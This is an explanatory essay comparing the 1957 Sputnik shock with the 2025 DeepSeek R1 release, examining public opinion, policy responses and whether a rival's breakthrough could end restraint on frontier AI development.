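# Sputnik moments and domestic pressure to abandon AI restraint

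## What is a Sputnik moment, and what restraint could it end?

A Sputnik moment is a sudden public sign of a rival's technological progress that many people at home treat as a reason for a national effort to catch up or stay ahead. The phrase goes back to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and much of the American public concluded that the United States had fallen behind. In Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?*, Roger Launius, a historian of spaceflight at the Smithsonian Institution, described it as a "trigger mechanism", an event that makes people agree they need to do something and so sets a new course. The word "moment" is a little misleading because, by his account, the pressure built up over time until the government accepted that it had to act differently.

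American politicians have reused the comparison ever since, often loosely. Ronald Reagan recalled Sputnik in 1983 after a federal commission reported mediocre standards in American schools. *Do sputnik moments spur educational reform?*, an article by a scholar of rhetoric in The Conversation, describes this case and several others. Barack Obama told Congress in January 2011, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment" (White House, 2011). He was referring to the growth of China's economy and the aftermath of the mortgage crisis rather than to a single launch or invention.

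On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American systems at a much lower cost. Six days later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a social-media post (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). Within days Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had used the phrase on the Senate floor.

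Not everyone accepted the comparison between DeepSeek and Sputnik. The British columnist Kenan Malik thought it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek (*DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, 2025). In July 2026 People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, blamed the label on analysts with a Cold War mentality (*Beyond Sputnik*, 2026). Looking back after a year, the technology writer M.G. Siegler judged that the moment had "sputtered", though he allowed that it had been something of a wake-up call (*DeepSought*, 2026).

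### Event, belief, demand and decision

Part of this disagreement arises because the phrase combines four things that happen in sequence: an event, such as a launch or the release of a model; a belief that people form about the rival's position; a demand that the government do something; and the government's decision. Here, *shock* means the first of these, sudden public evidence that a rival has advanced in a technology, whatever the rival's true position. A shock becomes a Sputnik moment only when people at home widely say that it requires a national effort.

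Schumer's speech, which Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, went through most of the chain. The event was a cheap and efficient chatbot that reached the top of Apple's app store within hours. The belief was that China was catching up, which Schumer called "all but official". The demand was that Congress pass legislation and make the investments the United States needed to win. The decision was up to Congress and the president.

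Any of these can be real while another is mistaken or missing. In 1957 the satellite was real but the belief was wrong, according to *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American satellite work was level with the Soviet effort, but the public and the press had little forewarning and concluded that the United States was behind. A few years later, many people believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that did not exist. CSIS traces that belief to leftover fear from Sputnik, an overblown congressional report and Democratic candidates who saw an opening in an election year.

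A leader can announce a Sputnik moment without one taking place, as Obama did in his 2011 speech. He proposed an agency for education research, modelled on the Pentagon's agency for defence research. The agency was never created and, according to the article in The Conversation, no lasting public debate followed.

A mistaken belief that China is racing may also help to make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that Americans have come to think the two countries are already racing, although China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to win. China may nevertheless feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. Its public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret programme would look much the same from outside, but the mechanism does not depend on what China is doing now. Shuxian Liu and David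 Gray Widder, who compared American and Chinese discussion of DeepSeek, describe a related loop in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). Governments use talk of a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and commentators then cite these as proof of the race.

Shocks can also increase demands for restraint. A *safety shock*, which is sudden public evidence that a technology is dangerous, tends to have this effect. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, for example, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum and Italy shut its reactors. A government that slows AI after a safety shock may later face a shock from a rival, and with it public pressure both to keep the restraint and to abandon it.

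### Four things a government can do

After a shock a government has four broad responses, and it can choose several at once.

- **Spend more.** After Sputnik the United States created NASA and put billions of dollars into education and research.
- **Loosen its own rules.** In Washington the belief in an arms race with China has led politicians of both parties to insist that AI rules must not hold back American innovation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents.
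- **Hamper the rival.** After R1, a House committee asked whether restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China through Singapore, and American officials took DeepSeek's success as a reason for more export controls, by Liu and Widder's account.
- **Break a limit it had accepted.** In September 1961 the United States resumed nuclear tests, two weeks after the Soviet Union ended a moratorium that both countries had observed since 1958.

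Breaking an accepted limit ends restraint by definition, but loosening a rule ends it only if the rule was holding development back. Repealing a compulsory safety test or a cap on training removes a limit on the models a company may train. Granting power station permits faster does not, though it may speed up the building of data centres.

A government can pay for chips, science teaching and safety research while still limiting the AI models anyone may train, at least for a while. But a larger stock of chips would let it exceed that limit more quickly if it later chose to.

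Hampering the rival may even make restraint easier, because a country with a comfortable lead risks less by slowing down. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American companies made their models harder to copy. The tighter chip rules followed a scandal at Nvidia, the American chip maker, as Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* explains, and were not a response to a Chinese breakthrough. So a government may try to hamper a rival even without a shock from it. Such controls are also a poor basis for a joint limit, since Chinese state media describe them as an attempt to strangle the country's industry.

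A surge of funding or new export controls after a Chinese release is therefore weak evidence about whether restraint can last. R1 could not have produced the fourth response because, in January 2025, the United States had not accepted any limit on training advanced models and so had none to break.

### What restraint exists to be ended

The restraint in question concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The Intelligence Index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, combines many tests into one score. In late November 2026, the leading public model on the index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

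*Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The word has become confusing because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. For example, the "SI" supply-chain agreement described in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) covers the chips, materials and networks behind ordinary AI systems.

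A government can restrain frontier AI by stopping or slowing its development. A *halt* is a binding commitment by one or more states not to train AI beyond a set limit. *Pacing* is deliberately slowing frontier development, for instance by limiting the computing power that companies may use or their use of AI to automate AI research. Delaying a finished model's release is neither of these because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, capabilities keep growing inside the company during the delay.

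Commitments to restraint vary widely in how firmly they bind. The weakest is a company's own pledge, such as a promise not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until safeguards are ready. As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish pledges of this kind, in frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. A company can rewrite its own pledge, so a rival's release could end this form of restraint without any government decision.

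A voluntary accord is a little firmer, because several parties make the same promise in public and each can embarrass the others. In late September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies agreed to one covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and controls and audits do not in themselves cap what a company may build. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

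National law binds companies whether or not they agree, and a government needs a formal act to undo it. Some AI law exists, notably the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks but does not stop them from training stronger ones. A legislature can still amend its own law in response to a shock, without any other country's consent.

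The strongest form of restraint is an international halt, and none is in force in early December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to something far narrower. In November the two presidents accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that a channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. Trump also told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

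### Why a halt by some states leaves room for a shock

A halt binds only the states that join it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones. If the United States and its allies stopped at a given level and China did not, Chinese companies would catch up in roughly that time at their present speed, and their next model would be the most capable in the world.

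If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they gain from following closely behind. ChinaTalk calls this effect "drafting", after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, and copy training material more cheaply than others created it. Without these advantages the gap would be about 13 to 14 months. ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on computing power or methods would erase a chunk of the country's lead but probably not all of it.

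That conclusion is about pacing and does not carry over to a long halt. A leader that slows down still advances, but under a halt the leader stops and even a slow follower eventually catches up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that advocates an international halt, accepts in *The Coalition* (2025) that such an agreement might have to last for decades. The loss of drafting would delay a shock by months or perhaps years, but would not rule one out over decades.

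Chinese companies often release *open-weight models*, such as R1, which would make such a shock hard to miss. Anyone can download and run these models, because their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how they behave, are public. A government can keep intelligence about a foreign laboratory secret, as the American government largely did with its knowledge of the Soviet satellite programme, but it cannot hide a model that its own citizens are already using. Users can also test an open-weight model for themselves, which might correct an exaggerated belief about the rival more quickly than in 1957, but would not calm people whose belief was accurate.

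China's participation would reduce the problem but not remove it. MIRI proposes a halt led by the United States and China, but expects that some states and companies would be hostile to it and that the promise of wealth and power would make some of them impossible to deter. It therefore proposes denying everyone the means to build superintelligence by unsafe methods, partly by controlling specialised chips. A member of the halt might also cheat, so the parties would need *verification*, a way for each to check that the others are keeping the agreement. The discovery of secret training would itself be a shock, since it would reveal a breach of trust as well as a technical advance.

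Whether a shock ends restraint may depend not only on the size of the rival's advance but also on how hard the limit is to undo, whether the rival has accepted the same limit, and whether the government can satisfy the demand for action by spending money or tightening export controls. No state has yet had to decide whether to keep a halt on frontier AI after a rival's breakthrough, so the evidence has to come from earlier limits on other technologies, polls of voters, and the terms of proposed halts.

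## What did Sputnik do to American opinion and policy?

In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both announced they would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Sputnik 1 therefore broke no agreed limit when it went into orbit on 4 October 1957. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a study of President Dwight Eisenhower's decisions, the American government knew a launch might come, but the public had assumed the United States would be first.

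The satellite was a metal ball weighing 184 pounds. The rocket that launched it worried people more, because the Soviet Union had tested the same type in August as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Many Americans concluded that the rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, although Soviet engineers had not yet made a warhead small enough to fit in the nose cone and could not be sure of landing one near its target.

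### October 1957: alarm among politicians, calm in the polls

Stuart Symington, a leading candidate for the next Democratic presidential nomination, called the launch further proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's thrift. The Harvard Crimson's *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957) reported that on 13 October Symington demanded immediate steps to catch up, although he accepted that the Soviet Union had no ICBM ready for use. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was less careful. A history published by NASA quotes him as saying that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon" beyond a doubt, and reports that Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning a public inquiry on the night of the launch.

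Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". But other remarks in the transcript, Eisenhower's *The President's News Conference* (1957), weakened that message. He conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, which he called important, and he wished that American missile work were "further ahead". He promised a scientific satellite by the end of 1958. On 8 October, he had quietly asked his outgoing defence secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket that could launch a satellite sooner.

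Early polls found much less public concern than these speeches suggest. Several of them appear in *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's record of a discussion among social scientists and officials a year later. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik was a blow to American prestige. Sixty per cent expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. A Minneapolis newspaper found that 65 per cent of its Minnesota sample believed the country could launch its own satellite within 30 days.

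An Opinion Research Corporation poll found that 13 per cent of respondents thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind the Soviet Union, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. A survey by Claude Robinson, described in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, may be the same poll, since its total for the last two answers is almost the same. Robinson also found that 95 per cent of Americans had heard of Sputnik and that 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought.

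These questions measured opinions about prestige, relative position and the likely next success, not fear of an attack, and two of the samples covered only a few places. Many respondents also knew little about the subject. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, in a chapter of Dick's *Historical Studies in the Societal Impact of Spaceflight* (2015), cites national surveys from six months before and six months after the launch. The share of respondents who had heard nothing about satellites fell from 54 per cent to 8 per cent, but only 20 per cent in the later survey connected satellites with competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

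### November 1957 to January 1958: a second satellite and a secret report

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which carried a dog and weighed more than 1,100 pounds. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* credits the American press's outcry over the first satellite with convincing the Soviets to go ahead.

Eisenhower spoke to the nation four days later. He said that the overall military strength of the United States and its allies was distinctly greater than that of the communist countries, and he appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. He also warned, in a line that Time highlighted, that "we could fall behind" in the years ahead. In a separate article, Time reported that the new defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had admitted at his first press conference that the country was behind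 in satellites and long-range missiles.

On the day of the speech, Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed an alarming report by a panel under H. Rowan Gaither, the head of the Ford Foundation. Eisenhower had appointed the panel in April, six months before Sputnik, to study a proposal to spend $40 billion on shelters against nuclear attack. The panel went far beyond that brief and estimated that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which American bombers would be almost completely vulnerable.

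The committee wanted to raise the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. It also wanted to protect the bombers, speed up work on submarine missiles and build fallout shelters across the country. Its top priorities, which did not include the shelters, would have cost $3–5 billion a year for five years. In December the Washington Post published a summary by its reporter Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that the report showed the country "in the gravest danger in its history".

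The committee was wrong about Soviet missiles. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed an ICBM programme in early testing with no preparations for deployment. Eisenhower had seen the pictures, but according to American Heritage (1997), the committee did not know about them.

The Navy then embarrassed the government on 6 December, when its Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. The Navy had planned the launch as one of a long series of tests, but after two Soviet satellites the press treated it as the American answer. The Army put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit on the night of 31 January 1958, using the kind of rocket that Eisenhower had asked for in October.

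Polls from this period show a more worried public. In late November, Gallup asked people whom they would blame for the Soviet lead in rocketry, and Bainbridge notes that only 3.8 per cent denied there was such a lead. But the question assumed the lead existed, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would have asserted it unprompted.

American Heritage reports better evidence, from survey questions that measured belief in a military danger. Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviets could destroy most American cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. These answers do not show how much of that belief Sputnik caused, because there are no matching figures from before the launch and Americans had feared nuclear war for years.

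### The missile gap and the election of 1960

Talk of a "missile gap" outlasted the excitement over satellites. The columnist Joseph Alsop published forecasts, said to be based on American intelligence estimates, that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs to the United States' 30 in 1960, and 1,500 to 130 in 1962. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the period, repeated these forecasts to support its warning.

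Between 1958 and 1961 Gallup asked four times which country was "farther ahead in the field of long-range missiles and rockets". Bainbridge gives the results:

| Date | Soviet Union ahead | United States ahead |
|---|---|---|
| October 1958 | 40% | 37% |
| February 1960 | 47% | 33% |
| February 1961 | 30% | 49% |
| Just after Alan Shepard's space flight of 5 May 1961 | 20% | 54% |

More Americans believed in a Soviet lead in early 1960 than in late 1958, although the United States was by then launching more satellites than the Soviet Union. A shock can evidently leave a mistaken belief that keeps spreading after the novelty fades, if politicians and columnists have reason to repeat it, as the Democrats did before the election.

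RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) says the mistaken belief in a missile gap influenced the very close presidential election that John F. Kennedy won for the Democrats. American Heritage says, more mildly, that talk of space and missile gaps helped him "to some extent". Both claims are plausible, but a poll on who led in missiles cannot show how many people voted on the issue, and many who believed in the gap would have voted Democratic anyway. In such a close election, even a small effect could have been decisive, so the claim is hard to prove or dismiss.

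The belief then reversed within a year. By February 1961, a month after Kennedy took office, Americans gave their own country a clear lead. This was before Shepard's flight and before the satellite photographs that confirmed an American advantage that summer. American successes in space may explain part of the change, since the United States had launched 31 satellites by the end of 1960. The Democrats also had less to gain from the charge once they ran the government. The poll totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

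### Did Americans panic?

Popular accounts often describe a national trauma. Dickson's *A Blow to the Nation* opens with the historian Daniel Boorstin's remark that no object so small and harmless had ever caused such consternation. According to The Globalist, the broadcaster Gabriel Heatter told listeners in January 1958 that the shock had hit many people as hard as Pearl Harbor. Officials at the time thought much the same. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) described near-hysteria at home that was making friendly countries more anxious. Eisenhower also wrote of a "wave of near-hysteria".

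The historian Yanek Mieczkowski disagrees, arguing that the vast majority of Americans did not panic and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. One of his examples is a Milwaukee newspaper that kept Sputnik off its front page because the local baseball team was in the World Series, according to The Space Review. He thinks some of the politicians were sincere, while others saw that a popular president had become vulnerable. Defence companies and scientists had their own interest in more government money. Johnson, one of the loudest voices, warned that the Soviets would soon be dropping bombs from space "like kids dropping rocks onto cars from freeway overpasses", according to History News Network.

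The polls of October 1957 support Mieczkowski, as does the judgement of Donald Michael, a social psychologist who reviewed the evidence at the seminar of October 1958. He concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington and not among the general public. Officials took their cue from newspapers, overestimated public alarm, and added to the confusion with their own statements. Accounts from the time are weak evidence of a mass panic because the people who reported hysteria were mostly in Washington and judged the country by its press.

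Mieczkowski's argument accounts less fully for the next three years. Half the public came to think that the Soviets led in missiles, and a third thought that American cities could be destroyed within hours. Most people who believed this apparently did not panic, but these were serious beliefs that politicians could use. Even in the calm first weeks, the reporter Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey had misgivings, though they seemed unconcerned.

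Americans who believed the Soviets were ahead also did not always want to spend more to catch up. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. When Gallup asked about a Moon programme at the end of May, 58 per cent did not want to spend the estimated $40 billion and 33 per cent did, according to Bainbridge. Yet in a June poll 51 per cent called it very important to be ahead of Russia in space exploration.

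#### Did Eisenhower handle it well?

Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, praises Eisenhower for refusing "hasty or extreme measures" but faults him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. The U-2 photographs support this praise. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, any Soviet lead in ICBM development was a few months at most, while according to American Heritage, the United States had the advantage throughout.

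Eisenhower could have reassured the public much more effectively by disclosing the U-2 flights. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, advised him to tell the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude, but Eisenhower refused. The flights violated Soviet airspace, and by American Heritage's account he feared that disclosure would endanger his attempts to come to terms with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on Berlin and nuclear testing. He also expected proof of American superiority to push the Soviets to spend more on arms. The secrecy helped to protect the talks, but it also allowed the missile-gap story to spread at home.

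Part of the failure had nothing to do with secrecy. Sherman Adams, the White House chief of staff, joked that the government had no interest in "an outer-space basketball game", and Vice President Richard Nixon thought the remark was disastrous for public opinion. The mixed messages of October and November did not help either.

How much Sputnik hurt Eisenhower politically is less clear. His Gallup approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, while American Heritage gives a fall from almost 80 to 50. But a struggling economy and a fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, were also hurting him. Robinson concluded that Eisenhower's popularity had dropped during the summer, before the launch, and that Sputnik did not lower it further.

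#### Responding to a public that did not panic

Payne (1994), in *Public opinion and external threats*, used declassified records to study whether Eisenhower responded to public opinion or manipulated it. He found that Eisenhower was much less worried than the public but still changed many defence programmes to meet what he took to be public demands. Eisenhower privately acknowledged that at least two-thirds of one spending supplement served to calm public fears rather than meet real security needs.

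This finding is compatible with Mieczkowski's if Eisenhower was responding to public opinion as Congress and the newspapers presented it to him. Otherwise the two would seem to conflict, since a president has little reason to pay for calming a public that is already calm. On 7 November he told the National Security Council that, according to information he had received that day, fear had "pervaded the population". The surveys did not support this. A government can therefore give in to a demand that most of its citizens are not making, and a leader who wants to keep a limit in place would do well to check polls as well as news coverage.

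### What the government did

Eisenhower responded mainly by spending more on defence. Sputnik, the Gaither committee's warnings and the Democrats' accusations about missiles added about $2 billion to the defence budget, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. In January 1958 he asked Congress for $1.26 billion in new money to speed up missile development, expand air defences and disperse the bomber force so that one attack could not destroy it (N.Z. Press Association's *Eisenhower Asks For Funds For Missiles*). He cut spending on hospitals and urban development to make room in the budget.

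He also created three lasting programmes in 1958:

- **ARPA**, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, took charge of military space work early in the year. McElroy set it up in the Defense Department to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing with one another.
- **NASA**, the civilian space agency, grew out of an older aeronautics body founded in 1915. Eisenhower signed the law creating it on 29 July.
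- **The National Defense Education Act** became law on 2 September. It paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The administration had put the cost of its original proposal at $1.6 billion over four years.

Sputnik was not the only cause of these measures. Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, argues that Eisenhower's space policy continued an existing strategy rather than reacting to Sputnik. Some evidence supports this view. Annual spending on missiles had already grown from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and the Air Force was working on a reconnaissance satellite before the launch. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that the plan to concentrate on science teaching also predated Sputnik. Eisenhower saw an advantage in Sputnik, because it had crossed many countries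 without a protest and so set a precedent for American spy satellites.

But Shanahan's claim is too strong for NASA and for the defence supplement. In February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted to keep all space work in the Defense Department, and he objected to spending on ventures with no security value. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders. Killian and his fellow science advisers changed his mind, while several senators were proposing space agencies or committees of their own. Sputnik probably determined the timing and size of programmes that already existed in part.

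The government also loosened one of its own rules. To keep satellite work separate from military missiles, it had given the project to the Navy, which was to use a new rocket. The Army therefore could not try to launch a satellite in September 1956, when its own rocket reached an altitude of 682 miles and might have been able to do so. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army team, had been told not to put a satellite in the nose cone. After Sputnik, the administration let the Army try. The rule had kept the American satellite programme open to foreign scientists and kept it from disrupting missile work, but it was not a safety limit, and no other country had a stake in it.

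The United States responded to Sputnik with money and new institutions, and it accepted a new limit rather than breaking an existing one. The main measures of 1957 and 1958 did nothing to hamper Soviet rocketry. The United States could hardly have slowed a rocket that the Soviets had largely developed themselves, whereas Chinese AI companies still want American chips.

### What Eisenhower refused

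Eisenhower gave his critics much less than they asked for. The defence increase was about $2 billion, while the Gaither committee wanted $3–5 billion a year excluding shelters. He also did not adopt the committee's nationwide shelter programme. An extra $100 million for defence against Soviet missiles was less than the committee had recommended, according to a Top Secret record of a budget discussion in ICAAD's collection of nuclear documents.

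Eisenhower turned down Symington's request for a special session of Congress. He was uncomfortable with federal scholarships, and he was not disappointed when the House of Representatives replaced the 10,000 scholarships a year in his own bill with loans. He saw no reason to pay for a quick look at the far side of the Moon. He also did not want to build large numbers of the first liquid-fuelled missiles, since better solid-fuelled ones would soon make them obsolete.

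Eisenhower's reasons were largely economic. He thought American security rested on a sound economy, and that the taxes and controls needed for a much larger military effort could turn the country into a "garrison state". At the November meeting he remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the committee's recommendations in full, whatever the effect on its people.

Eisenhower could more easily refuse demands for more spending because he had been a famous general, could not run for a third term, and had photographs showing that the alarm was mistaken. A president who faced an accurate report of a rival's lead would have at most the first two advantages. Eisenhower could also compromise by spending somewhat more while still spending less than others demanded. A limit on how far a technology may advance leaves less room for compromise.

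### The test moratorium

On 22 August 1958, between signing the NASA law and the education act, Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States stopped testing at the end of October, about a year after Sputnik, and the Soviets stopped a few days later. The United States was still observing the moratorium in February 1960, when nearly half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles.

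The Sputnik shock therefore did not prevent a new form of restraint, a moratorium on nuclear tests. But the moratorium did not cover rockets, so the government could answer public concern by building more missiles, funding science and launching satellites while keeping its promise on tests. The Soviet Union had also stopped testing, so the United States was not holding back alone.

A halt on frontier AI would be a harder case if the shock came from a new foreign model. The halt would forbid the most direct response, building a more capable American model, and a government could not meet demand for one just by spending more on science education.

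## What did DeepSeek's R1 change in American politics and markets?

In January 2025 the United States had no halt on AI development in place, so its politicians and companies could respond to R1 however they liked. Several measures that people later connected with R1 had begun before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

### A week's delay, then a market fall

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and R1, a *reasoning model* developed from V3, on 20 January 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. R1 showed users those steps, which was unusual at the time.

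Investors took several days to react. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main price movements to 24–27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the model's popularity had circulated. By then DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, which Nolan, in *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech*, describes as the worst one-day loss on record. American shares as a whole lost about $1 trillion.

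The losses fell mainly on companies that supply computing power. A semiconductor index lost 9.1 per cent and the S&P 500 only 1.5 per cent, while Meta, which buys huge numbers of Nvidia's chips to build its own AI, gained 1.9 per cent. Investors seem to have worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, rather than that American AI companies would lose to China. Taboga presents this as an interpretation and does not try to isolate R1's effect, since companies were also reporting earnings that week.

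Politicians described 27 January, the day share prices fell, as a national setback. Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before, and Schumer repeated the phrase on the 27th in a short Senate speech, *Artificial Intelligence*. He also referred to "today's announcement from China", although DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and that day's news was the market fall. In a second speech, published by Senate Democrats, he said the shock was nothing compared with what would happen if China were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

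Trump's response was more relaxed. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also "a positive", and hoped American companies could find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, also spoke of a wake-up call. Within a day or so, leaders of both parties agreed that the country had to do better. Schumer wanted new investment, while Trump at first saw a chance to spend less.

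### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost $5.576 million alarmed investors. The company had published the figure in a technical paper released with the model in December, about a month before the market fell. It calculated the cost by multiplying 2,788,000 hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Gregory Allen pointed out that the $5 million covered only the final, successful run of V3's main training. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model for users. Allen, who directs an AI research centre at CSIS, therefore thought it unfair to compare the figure with the hundreds of millions that American companies spend on developing a model.

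A later peer-reviewed paper put the computing cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. Neither sum includes the cost of buying the machines. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that relied on anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers, but that is not the cost of R1 either, because the servers also did other work.

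Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation focused on innovation policy, made a fairer comparison at the same hearing. Fist (2025) estimated that V3 used about a tenth as much computing as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of roughly equal ability that had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year across the industry, so he concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend. By his own numbers, though, V3 used only about a quarter of the computing the trend would predict, because a fourfold annual fall amounts to about two and a half times in eight months. But most of the evidence for DeepSeek's efficiency came from DeepSeek, and later analysts doubted some of it.

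The low price to users was easier to check. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) users sent to R1 and $2.19 for each million the model produced. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for its comparable model, o1-preview, at $15 and $60. Anyone with enough rented chips could also run R1 without paying DeepSeek.

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

According to Taboga, R1's published scores at release were about level with those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. Fist and Allen judged DeepSeek's models comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which put the company some months behind. These assessments differ partly because Fist's estimate of an eight-month lag is based on V3, not R1. The gap in reasoning was probably smaller.

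Later evidence also showed that China was close behind the United States. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes an analysis by Stanford researchers, who found that the best Chinese open-weight models had nearly matched the leading closed models by the end of 2025. V4, the long-awaited successor to R1, still trailed its American competitors on standard tests when DeepSeek released it in April 2026, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

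Schumer's claim that China was catching up was therefore roughly right, unlike the claim of a missile gap. Other beliefs about R1 were wrong, and some lasted. As late as April 2026, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) said that R1 had used "local chips", although DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's. Users of an open-weight model cannot tell from the weights which chips trained it or how much the training cost.

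China's progress was already public before January. *Whack-a-Chip*, a paper from November 2024, had described how Chinese companies, including Tencent, trained leading models on chips that American export rules allowed. It drew much less attention than R1, perhaps because it came with no popular app or fall in share prices. Allen thought the coverage of DeepSeek was out of proportion to its technical achievement. He attributed this partly to the visible reasoning steps, which users of free chatbots had not seen before and clearly enjoyed, and partly to interest in a model from China.

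Fist blamed the government for being caught by surprise. DeepSeek's research was public, but officials lacked the staff to assess it, so they based their first reaction on DeepSeek's account of its own models. He proposed that a small team with experience training advanced models assess foreign systems before they made the news. Such a team could not have prevented the shock, but it might have told the Senate on 27 January which developments were new and which were a month old.

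### Spending by companies, mostly planned already

In the week before the market fell on 27 January, Trump announced the Stargate Project, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure. A few days later, still before the fall, Meta raised its planned investment for 2025 to as much as $65 billion. R1 cannot have prompted Stargate and probably did not prompt Meta's increase, since investors had not yet reacted and such plans take longer than a few days to prepare.

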